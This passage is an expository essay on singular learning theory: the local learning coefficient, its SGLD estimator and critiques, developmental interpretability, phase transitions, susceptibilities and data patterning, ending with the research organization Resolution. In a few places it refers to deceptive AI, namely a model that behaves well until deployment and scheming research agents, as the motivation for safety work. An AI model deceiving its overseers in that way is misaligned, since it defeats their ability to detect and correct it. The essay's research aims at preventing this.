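Two points with different LLCs differ in their surrounding geometry, but they may or may not differ in behavior. In the earlier example of a curve with a cusp, the LLC is lower at the cusp than elsewhere, although under SLT's usual assumptions every point on the curve represents the same function.

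### Volume instead of curvature

You can't use a parameter count to distinguish a network that memorizes its training data from a network of the same size that has found a general rule. Many researchers have instead looked at the volume of the basin around the trained weights, because a solution that fills more of parameter space takes fewer bits to locate. Nobody can compute that volume directly in millions of dimensions, so researchers usually treat the basin as a bowl and use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to describe its curvature. But in neural networks many, and often most, of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero, and a bowl with zero curvature in some direction has infinite volume.

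Hoogland and van Wingerden propose measuring how fast the volume shrinks. Let $w^*$ be a minimum, $K(w)$ the loss at $w$ minus the loss at $w^*$, and $V(\varepsilon)$ the volume of nearby parameters with $K(w) < \varepsilon$. The LLC is the exponent $\lambda$ in the volume law given earlier, applied to this neighborhood alone. When the multiplicity is 1, the law is $V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ for small $\varepsilon$, where $c$ is a constant. In that case, the LLC is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance $\varepsilon$ halves.

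With one parameter $w$ and $K = w^2$, the good parameters lie between $-\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the volume is $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. If $K = w^4$, the volume is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. Cutting $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 10,000 leaves 1% of the volume in the first case and 10% in the second.

At $w = 0$, the second derivative of $w^4$ is zero, so the Hessian has rank 0. Half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC, but here the bound is 0 and the LLC is 1/4. The rank also cannot separate $w^4$ from $w^6$, whose LLC is 1/6. (The essay at first called the rank an upper bound, and its authors later corrected this.)

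The LLC also differs from flatness. The landscape $K = 0.0001w^2$ is extremely flat, yet its LLC is 1/2, the same as for $w^2$, because curvature changes only the constant $c$. At moderate tolerances it has far more volume than $w^4$, and $w^4$ has more only when $\varepsilon$ falls below $10^{-8}$. For the same reason, the LLC is 1/2 at every minimum for the earlier network $f(x) = abx$, even though the curvature varies between minima, so it avoids the defect that flatness has there.

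The LLC measures how precisely a particular architecture must set its weights, which need not match what people mean by simplicity. Lau, who led the work on estimating it, and his colleagues answered Skalse's criticism with an example of their own:

$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 if $f_1$ is the right answer and 1/16 if $f_2$ is, so this model finds the lookup table simpler to implement. They thought real networks might behave better, since weights in a network work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made answers. They offered this as an intuition and a direction for research.

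### The estimator

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned the definition into a procedure. They measure how much the loss rises when the weights wander near $w^*$:

1. Compute the training loss $R_n(w^*)$ at the trained weights, where $n$ is the number of examples.
2. Starting from $w^*$, take a random batch of examples and change the weights by
$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\left[\frac{n}{\log n}\nabla R_B(w) + \gamma(w - w^*)\right] + \text{noise}.$$
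The gradient of the batch loss $R_B$ pushes the weights downhill, the term with $\gamma$ pulls them back toward $w^*$, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\eta$, the step size.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, discard the early steps, and average the loss over the remaining ones.
4. Subtract the loss at the center and rescale:
$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left[\overline{R_n(w_t)} - R_n(w^*)\right].$$

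Step 2 is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Ideally, the walk visits each setting in proportion to its probability under a softened, localized version of the posterior. The factor $1/\log n$ softens the posterior. It comes from Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, which uses the same temperature to approximate the free energy.

We can check in one dimension that this recovers the exponent. With 10,000 examples, $n/\log n$ is about 1,086. If the walk samples perfectly and the pull is negligible, the average excess loss is 0.00046 for $K = w^2$ and 0.00023 for $K = w^4$. Multiplying by 1,086 gives the exponents, 1/2 and 1/4.

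The pull must be strong enough to keep the walk in one basin. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as covering the whole minimum without including its neighbors. But a pull that is too strong outweighs the loss. For $K = w^2$ and 10,000 examples, $\gamma = 1$ barely changes the estimate, while $\gamma = 2{,}170$ lowers it from 1/2 to about 1/4. For difficult runs, Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the coefficient is the same with a soft pull as with a hard boundary.

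They found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain never spreads out and the estimate is too low, while too large a step causes numerical errors that inflate the estimate or send it to infinity. To check the step size, they borrow the acceptance probability from a related sampler that rejects inaccurate steps, and they aim for an average of 0.90 to 0.95. If the average is lower, the steps should be smaller. (In their appendix, they recommend larger steps in this case, evidently by mistake.) The chain must run until the loss stops rising, because even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate.

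A negative estimate is a warning sign, because the true LLC cannot be negative. The walk has reached a lower loss than at its starting point, either because $w^*$ was not a minimum or because the walk escaped to another basin. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) shows such an escape as a sudden drop in the recorded loss. Smaller steps helped, but the chain then had to be longer. Exact values were hard to obtain, but the study's estimates still put the solutions in the order that theory predicts. Hoogland and van Wingerden had set correct ordering as the practical standard and warned readers to expect "annoying hyperparameter tuning".

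### Checks against known values

The 2023 essay listed calibration as unfinished work. Lau and colleagues did it in a later version of their paper using deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. A single matrix could compute the same function as such a network, but the network's loss landscape is highly singular, and Miki Aoyagi had derived a formula for its learning coefficient.

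The researchers ran 545 experiments on randomly generated networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters. They used between 10,000 and 50,000 sampling steps and discarded the first 90%. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across this range of network sizes, including when sampling started from a solution found by SGD. Some chains diverged, and the researchers had to retune the settings for each size of network. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, so the comparison assumes that the LLC varies little between them.

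The true LLC of an ordinary network isn't known, so estimates can't be checked against it. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 while varying one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated LLC and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. This fits Hoogland's explanation of generalization, although the experiment doesn't show that the lower LLC caused the better accuracy.

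Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, looked at why SGLD works. Existing proofs that it converges generally assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow. A deep linear network with $N$ layers breaks this condition because its loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$. Earlier results show that a close relative of SGLD diverges on losses like these. When Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, they still recovered useful information about the local geometry. A version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each parameter did best. Why sampling works on these networks remains an open theoretical problem.

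### Networks that are only approximately singular

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has used LLC estimates in his own research, accepts Watanabe's theorems but doubts that they describe real networks. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that almost any small imperfection in how a network represents its task removes an exact singularity, unless the singularity comes from a symmetry that the architecture guarantees. The theorems then give the coefficient of the imperfect loss landscape, but in the worst case the amount of data needed before this coefficient matters grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

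The one-parameter landscape $K = w^4 + aw^2$ with $a = 0.01$ shows the difficulty. The quadratic term is larger very close to zero, so the exact LLC is 1/2. But when $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.01, the volume shrinks by a factor of 3.2, almost exactly what an exponent of 1/4 would give. The true exponent appears only at much smaller tolerances. From $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$, the volume shrinks by a factor of 9.95, compared with 10 for an exponent of 1/2.

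The estimator has the same problem even with perfect sampling. Without a pull to the center, it would return about 0.27 at 1,000 examples, 0.36 at 100,000 and 0.50 at 100 million. The 0.27 is wrong as an estimate of the limit, but it describes the landscape well at the scale 1,000 examples can resolve.

Vaintrob's own examples, which have many dimensions, include a network that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. He cites a mean-field analysis in which the free energy depends on how the weights are distributed across all the neurons, and no single singularity determines it. The resulting coefficient is an integral that may be irrational, whereas a learning coefficient is always rational.

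His other example is the approximation of a large matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT gives a useful answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent components, are exactly zero and the others are well above zero. In trained networks, however, the singular values tend to fall off gradually, roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the thousandth value is still about 6% of the first. Vaintrob reports that treating the small values as zero in this case gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though he leaves out much of the calculation.

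Chen and Murfet (2025) give the most developed answer from SLT's defenders in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They split the patterns in a sequence of text into components and prove that LLC estimates are insensitive to components below a threshold. The estimate therefore describes a simplified, "effective" version of the data, and the sampling temperature sets how much detail it includes. In the one-parameter example, an estimate at a coarse setting would leave out $aw^2$ and give the LLC of $w^4$.

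On this answer, the measured number is not the theoretical LLC of the true data distribution, but it still has a sensible meaning. This interpretation works best when large and small effects are clearly separated. If effect sizes vary gradually, as Vaintrob's singular values do, the estimate should keep changing with the temperature, and no single temperature gives the right answer.

The argument came up again in 2026 in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the partial retraction that recommended mean-field theory over SLT. One commenter objected that SLT studies the limit of unlimited data, which is the opposite of the case where a network has more parameters than examples. A defender replied that asymptotic expansions are common and successful in applied mathematics, and that only experiments can show where they are valid. The commenter answered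 that heuristic arguments and worked cases could show this too, and added that they would not be surprised if estimators of the learning coefficient were far from the real value. They also guessed that networks usually generalize before there is enough data for SLT's leading terms to dominate, and asked the defender for opposing predictions. Checking those predictions would be a better test than either general argument.

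Vaintrob thinks highly of the experiments. In a LessWrong comment, *We have pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT*, he reports that LLC estimates for modular-addition networks closely track the known complexity of the networks' algorithms, for both memorizing and generalizing solutions. He would prefer to call the estimate a heat capacity, after the corresponding quantity in physics, and to drop the claim that singularities explain its value.

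### Single attention heads

An LLC for the whole network doesn't show which part is complex. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced two variations. The weight-refined LLC varies only one component's weights and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the full training mix.

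They applied both to a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They first sorted the heads by function. Induction heads continue repeated patterns, so if B followed A earlier, they predict B after the next A. Other heads mostly memorize common word sequences. They then grouped the heads by how their weight-refined LLCs changed over training, and the groups matched the functional types. In the second layer, heads with higher values tended to have memorized more sequences, while heads with lower values followed simpler rules such as matching brackets.

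The test on code was more demanding because it produced a prediction. Two induction heads had nearly identical weight-refined LLCs on the general training data, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head specialized in patterns common in code. They disabled each head in turn and looked at where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, the affected examples contained more punctuation and special characters, as predicted.

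These comparisons need the estimates to be in the right order, but not to be accurate. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee accuracy in transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. The theory also requires the weights to be at a minimum, which they say is unlikely during training. The estimates' agreement with independent tests is good evidence that they carry information about these heads, though this evidence comes from one small architecture.

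### How far a model can be compressed

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a paper that Hoogland co-wrote, tested the LLC on much larger models. If a solution occupies a large volume, its weights can tolerate coarse rounding. For a model with $d$ weights and an acceptable loss increase of $\varepsilon$, an informal volume argument gives the number of bits needed per weight as roughly

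$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The researchers used the Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and have public checkpoints from throughout training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels and recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs needed more levels. The relationship was close to linear over a large part of training, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

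This evidence is weaker than it looks in the figure. The LLC and the required number of levels both rise during training, and the researchers found similar curves when they plotted the levels against the training step alone. They also left some checkpoints out of the fits. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the paper sometimes describes the fit in bits and sometimes in levels.

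Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave mixed results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLCs were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. Noise proportional to each weight did more damage to models with higher LLCs, as expected, while noise of a fixed size gave no simple pattern. Removing attention heads at random produced curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

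The biggest problem is that the LLC estimates were only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. With an LLC of 300 and 6.9 billion weights, the formula gives about 0.00000004 bits per weight at the chosen tolerance, far below what any real rounding scheme needs. The experiment therefore supports a link between the LLC estimate and compressibility within one model's training, but not the formula's prediction of how many bits are needed.

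The sampling settings may be part of the reason. Urdshals and colleagues used a pull of $\gamma = 300$ and replaced $n/\log n$ with 30, because the theoretically justified temperature was unstable. With these settings, even a perfect sampler would return 0.08 for $K = w^2$ and 0.48 for $K = 100w^2$, although the LLC of both is 1/2. A pull this strong makes the estimate depend on curvature again. The researchers compared estimates only between checkpoints of the same model with the same settings, assuming that such distortions stay roughly constant during training.

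## Phase transitions and the developmental interpretability agenda

The basic method of developmental interpretability is to compare checkpoints of the same model. The field's founders expected the most important differences between checkpoints to arise during phase transitions. SLT defines phase transitions precisely for Bayesian learning but not for SGD.

### Two kinds of sudden change

Suppose region A of parameter space reaches a loss of 0.101 with $\lambda = 2$, and region B a loss of 0.100 with $\lambda = 12$. Leaving out the smaller terms, their free energies differ by

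$$F_A - F_B \approx 0.001\,n - 10\log n.$$

The posterior puts more probability on A while this difference is negative and on B once it is positive, which happens at about $n = 117{,}000$. The switch is abrupt. At 110,000 examples, A has about 99.8% of the two regions' combined probability, and at 125,000 examples B has more than 99.9%. A regular model has no such jumps, because its posterior narrows around one point as data accumulate.

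A phase transition in the posterior occurs as the number of training examples grows, whereas a sudden change in an SGD run occurs as a single point moves through the loss landscape over training steps, with the training set fixed in size. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for a single particle, the closest analogue of an SGD run. They still conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are phase transitions in SLT's sense, because the geometry of the loss landscape governs both the path of SGD and the movements of the posterior. This makes a connection plausible, but if a high barrier separates two regions of the landscape, the posterior can jump from one to the other while SGD stays in the first.

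### The 2023 agenda

Mechanistic interpretability researchers usually try to reverse-engineer a finished network. In their July 2023 agenda, Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden proposed understanding the network through its training history, as biologists understand an organism by following its development from the embryo. Naomi Saphra had already urged researchers to study intermediate checkpoints. Hoogland said his group differed mainly in emphasizing phase transitions as SLT describes them.

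The argument starts from the working hypothesis that enough of a network's structure forms in transitions to make them a useful unit of study. The leading example was induction heads, which appear rather suddenly in language models. The argument continues that researchers can detect transitions because measurable quantities such as the learning coefficient should change sharply there. Detection would tell them when to look and, if they can trace the change to particular weights, where to look. In the best case, they could prevent a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness from forming, or stop the training run.

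The last step is the hardest, because a jump in the learning coefficient does not show what the network has learned. A commenter asked whether researchers could anticipate a transition. Murfet answered that the loss is a lagging indicator and that, in the group's limited experience, the learning coefficient had changed earlier, but he did not know whether it changed early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

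Alignment researcher John Wentworth thought there was a stronger case for the agenda than the one its proponents had made. He argued that a network changes slowly enough between transitions for observers to extrapolate and prepare, but that extrapolation fails at transitions, which makes them the most important moments for safety. This argument does not require most of a network's knowledge to form during transitions, but it does assume that observers measure the right quantities between transitions, since a slow change in a quantity nobody tracks can also surprise them.

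The plan began with six months of sanity checks. The group would collect known examples of transitions, analyze them with existing tools, and compare the results with the structures in the finished networks. It would then build tools that give finer information. The agenda also listed four ways it could fail:

- Transitions are too infrequent, and most structures form gradually.
- They are too frequent, and nobody can pick out the important ones.
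- They are too large, and each one involves most of the network.
- They are too isolated, and understanding each one doesn't add up to an understanding of the whole.

Hoogland and colleagues had some evidence against the third possibility. Networks can learn well even when training is confined to a space of very few dimensions, which suggests that many changes are local.

### Polygons in a toy model

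*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (October 2023) tested the conjecture on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two numbers, then reconstructs the inputs from those numbers. Its weights assign each input an arrow in the plane. At many of the points where training plateaus, the arrows form a regular polygon.

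A pentagon leaves out one of the six inputs and has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7. A hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. The extra 1.5 comes from three parameters that must be precise in the hexagon (two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one bias), each adding one half. Because the hexagon has the lower loss, the posterior should move to it from the pentagon once there is enough data, which is about 600 examples according to the free energy formula. The researchers sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each size and found the switch between 600 and 700.

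They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square so that the path would cross several plateaus. As the loss fell in steps, the estimated LLC rose. In another 400 runs started from posterior samples, the plateaus again matched the theoretical solutions.

This shows that the same solutions organize both kinds of learning. But the pentagon-to-hexagon switch, the theory's best prediction, never appeared in the SGD runs, which moved between variants of the square and the pentagon. The researchers therefore proposed the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", that every transition in training has a matching transition in the posterior, though a posterior transition may never occur in training. Their calculations supported this for all but two of the transitions they saw, and were inconclusive for those two. Even if the hypothesis is true, researchers can't use it to predict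 which transitions a training run will go through, or at which step.

### Stages of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to improve later predictions without any change to its weights. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues studied how this ability forms in two small transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and solved regression problems. Each input was a series of noisy examples of a hidden linear rule, and the model had to infer the rule to predict the next answer.

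The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training and drew a boundary wherever the curve briefly flattened. They then looked for changes in behavior and structure within each stage. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, the LessWrong essay that accompanied the paper, stressed that this method finds stages without prior knowledge of the model or the data. A later version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, reports the following stages, where LM stands for the language model, LR stands for the regression model, and a token is a word or part of a word.

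| Stage | Training steps | Main change | Does the loss clearly show the end of the stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone | No |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and uses word position | No |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token develop | No |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears | No |
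| LM5 | 17,000 onward | No significant change | – |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples | Yes |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples | Yes |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalization weights go to zero | No |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers | No |
| LR5 | 320,000 onward | No significant change | – |

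All four boundaries in the language model and the last two in the regression model were visible in the LLC but not clearly in the loss. Measures of curvature missed three of the four boundaries in the regression model. The stages were fairly repeatable. Five runs of the language model with different random seeds all had stages LM1 to LM4, although LM5 split further in three. The exact boundaries depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat it must be to count as a plateau.

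The results fit the original picture of phase transitions less well. In the worked example, the posterior moves to a region with a higher learning coefficient, but the estimated LLC fell during LM3, LR3 and LR4, as if the networks were becoming simpler. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem. The stages are also long, whereas the agenda had emphasized sudden jumps. LR2 lasted 39,000 steps, and its boundaries are pauses in a gradual change.

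The study also doesn't show that the geometry causes the development. Its published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), dropped "Drives" from the title and more accurately calls the evidence "suggestive". The researchers expect only large-scale changes to show up as separate stages in a whole network's LLC. This leaves the agenda's first worry, that most structures form without a visible transition, largely unanswered.

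### From transitions to data

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, reviewed the agenda for LessWrong's retrospective on posts from 2023. She called it one of the most interesting in the field because it tries to understand deep learning directly and has a suitable mathematical tool. But she doubted that phase transitions should be its central object, because SLT might explain generalization whether or not phase transitions are important. Generalization matters for alignment because developers need to know when an alignment method that works in training will keep working elsewhere. Kosoy added that a sufficiently universal theory of generalization might help specify how an AI should infer human values from behavior.

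She thought SLT lacked two pieces. One was an account of a learning algorithm that computers can run, since exact Bayesian inference is intractable. The algorithm could be SGD, or a sampling method whose speed depends on some geometric quantity, just as the amount of data needed depends on the learning coefficient. The other was an explanation of what sets neural networks apart from other singular models. She wrote that with both, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning. In their exchange, Skalse and Murfet had identified much the same gaps.

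Hoogland's emphasis moved toward generalization too. In a September 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, he argued that data determine a model's internal structure and that this structure determines its behavior. He observed that the standard alignment techniques are ordinary training methods with different data. On this view, alignment consists of choosing the right data. The difficulty, which had also motivated the LLC, is that models that look alike in training can behave differently later. As for Kosoy's first missing piece, Hoogland still modeled SGD as an idealized Bayesian learner and proposed to test the resulting predictions on real networks.

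The main tool in this newer work is the susceptibility, which measures how some property of a model would change if the training data shifted slightly. Hoogland presented it as the first term of an expansion and hoped that one or two more terms would cover larger shifts. But such expansions are least reliable when the shift is large, and his main example of a dangerous failure, a deceptive model that behaves well until deployment, may involve a large shift.

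Several related methods appeared within a few months. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) measured whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together when the weights vary slightly. If they do, this suggests that the network handles the two inputs similarly. The method separated addition from division in a network trained on both, and it grouped photographs roughly by biological and everyday categories. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a project that Hoogland conceived and led, returned to the older interest in stages and aimed, as he described it in the talk, to find which training examples are responsible for a given transition. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 interpretable clusters in a model with 14 million parameters.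 Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a common interpretability tool, had found in a somewhat larger model, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

*Patterning*, by George Wang and Murfet, turns the method around by starting from a desired structure and calculating which data should produce it. Let $\mu$ be a list of measurements of the model, such as the LLCs of two solutions, and let $h$ describe how much weight each kind of training example gets. For small changes,

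$$d\mu = \chi\,dh,$$

where each entry of the matrix $\chi$ is a susceptibility. Researchers can estimate $\chi$ from an existing model by sampling nearby weights, as they do for the LLC. The smallest change in the data that produces a desired change $d\mu_{\text{target}}$ is then

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also works when there are more kinds of data than measurements.

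Suppose there are two competing solutions, N and E, and two kinds of example. One more unit of the first kind raises N's LLC by 3 and E's by 1, while one more unit of the second raises N's by 1 and E's by 3. To lower N's LLC by 1 and raise E's by 1, we solve $3h_1 + h_2 = -1$ and $h_1 + 3h_2 = 1$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the changes in the amount of each kind. This gives half a unit less of the first kind and half a unit more of the second. Lowering N's LLC relative to E's should then shift the posterior toward N.

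Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction heads in the 3-million-parameter language model. They used susceptibilities to identify tokens that continue an earlier pattern, then multiplied the weight of those tokens in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models for each setting. Multiplying by 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Higher multipliers made them form earlier, and models with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads, where ordinary models had one or two. The success of the susceptibilities in identifying the relevant tokens is more useful than the loss of induction heads, since a model can be expected not to learn a skill that training doesn't reward.

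The other experiment was harder because two rules fit the training data equally well. Transformers had to classify strings of parentheses as correctly formed or not. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could get perfect training accuracy by checking the nesting or by merely counting, and only the omitted strings showed which rule it had learned. On those strings, 100 models trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy, so most of them were counting.

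Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should make one rule more complex than the other. When they added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses, the LLC rose for models that checked nesting and barely changed for models that counted. All 100 models trained on this modified data learned to count, and they averaged 0.4% accuracy on the omitted strings. Both rules reject the added strings, so these strings gave the models no direct evidence of which rule to follow.

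The attempt to favor nesting worked less well. The researchers added strings that should have raised the LLC of the counting rule, but the LLC fell for both rules, and fell more for nesting. Average accuracy still rose from 31% to 50%, as they wanted, but not for the reason they had predicted. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation, which casts doubt on Hoogland's hope of extending the method to big distribution shifts. The procedure also began with 30 finished models that the researchers had already tested on the omitted strings. Developers worried about a deceptive model may have no comparable set of labeled examples.

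### Resolution and automated research

Timaeus's work is now part of Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders include Hoogland, Murfet and van Wingerden. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, leads the research. Resolution later announced a \$160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which \$52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

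Resolution wants reasons to believe, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that the system's good behavior in testing will carry over to situations nobody can control. It plans to pursue several lines of theory at once, though it admits all of them could fail, and it is relying heavily on automated research. Its founders argue that theory gives AI systems a better way to tell real progress from apparent progress, writing that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Resolution's computer-checked proof of Hironaka's theorem was an early result of this approach, but the founders think choosing good definitions and worthwhile theorems is harder to automate than proving clearly stated ones.

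Hoogland had discussed automation in *Building AI Research Fleets*, a January 2025 essay that argues that automating research is a problem of building institutions. It draws an analogy to the Industrial Revolution, which divided craftsmen's work into specialized tasks on an assembly line instead of producing mechanical craftsmen. Resolution similarly plans to combine many AI agents with human researchers who judge which directions are promising. Its founders are not confident that this will work in time, even with AI systems that aren't scheming, because mistakes in research judgment can be very hard to catch.

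They also write that SLT might provide the "knobs" of training (the points at which an intervention would best influence a model) but not the settings (what the model's behavior should be). For the settings they look to scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge. In the parentheses experiment, Wang and Murfet could choose the target themselves because anyone can check whether a short string is correctly nested.
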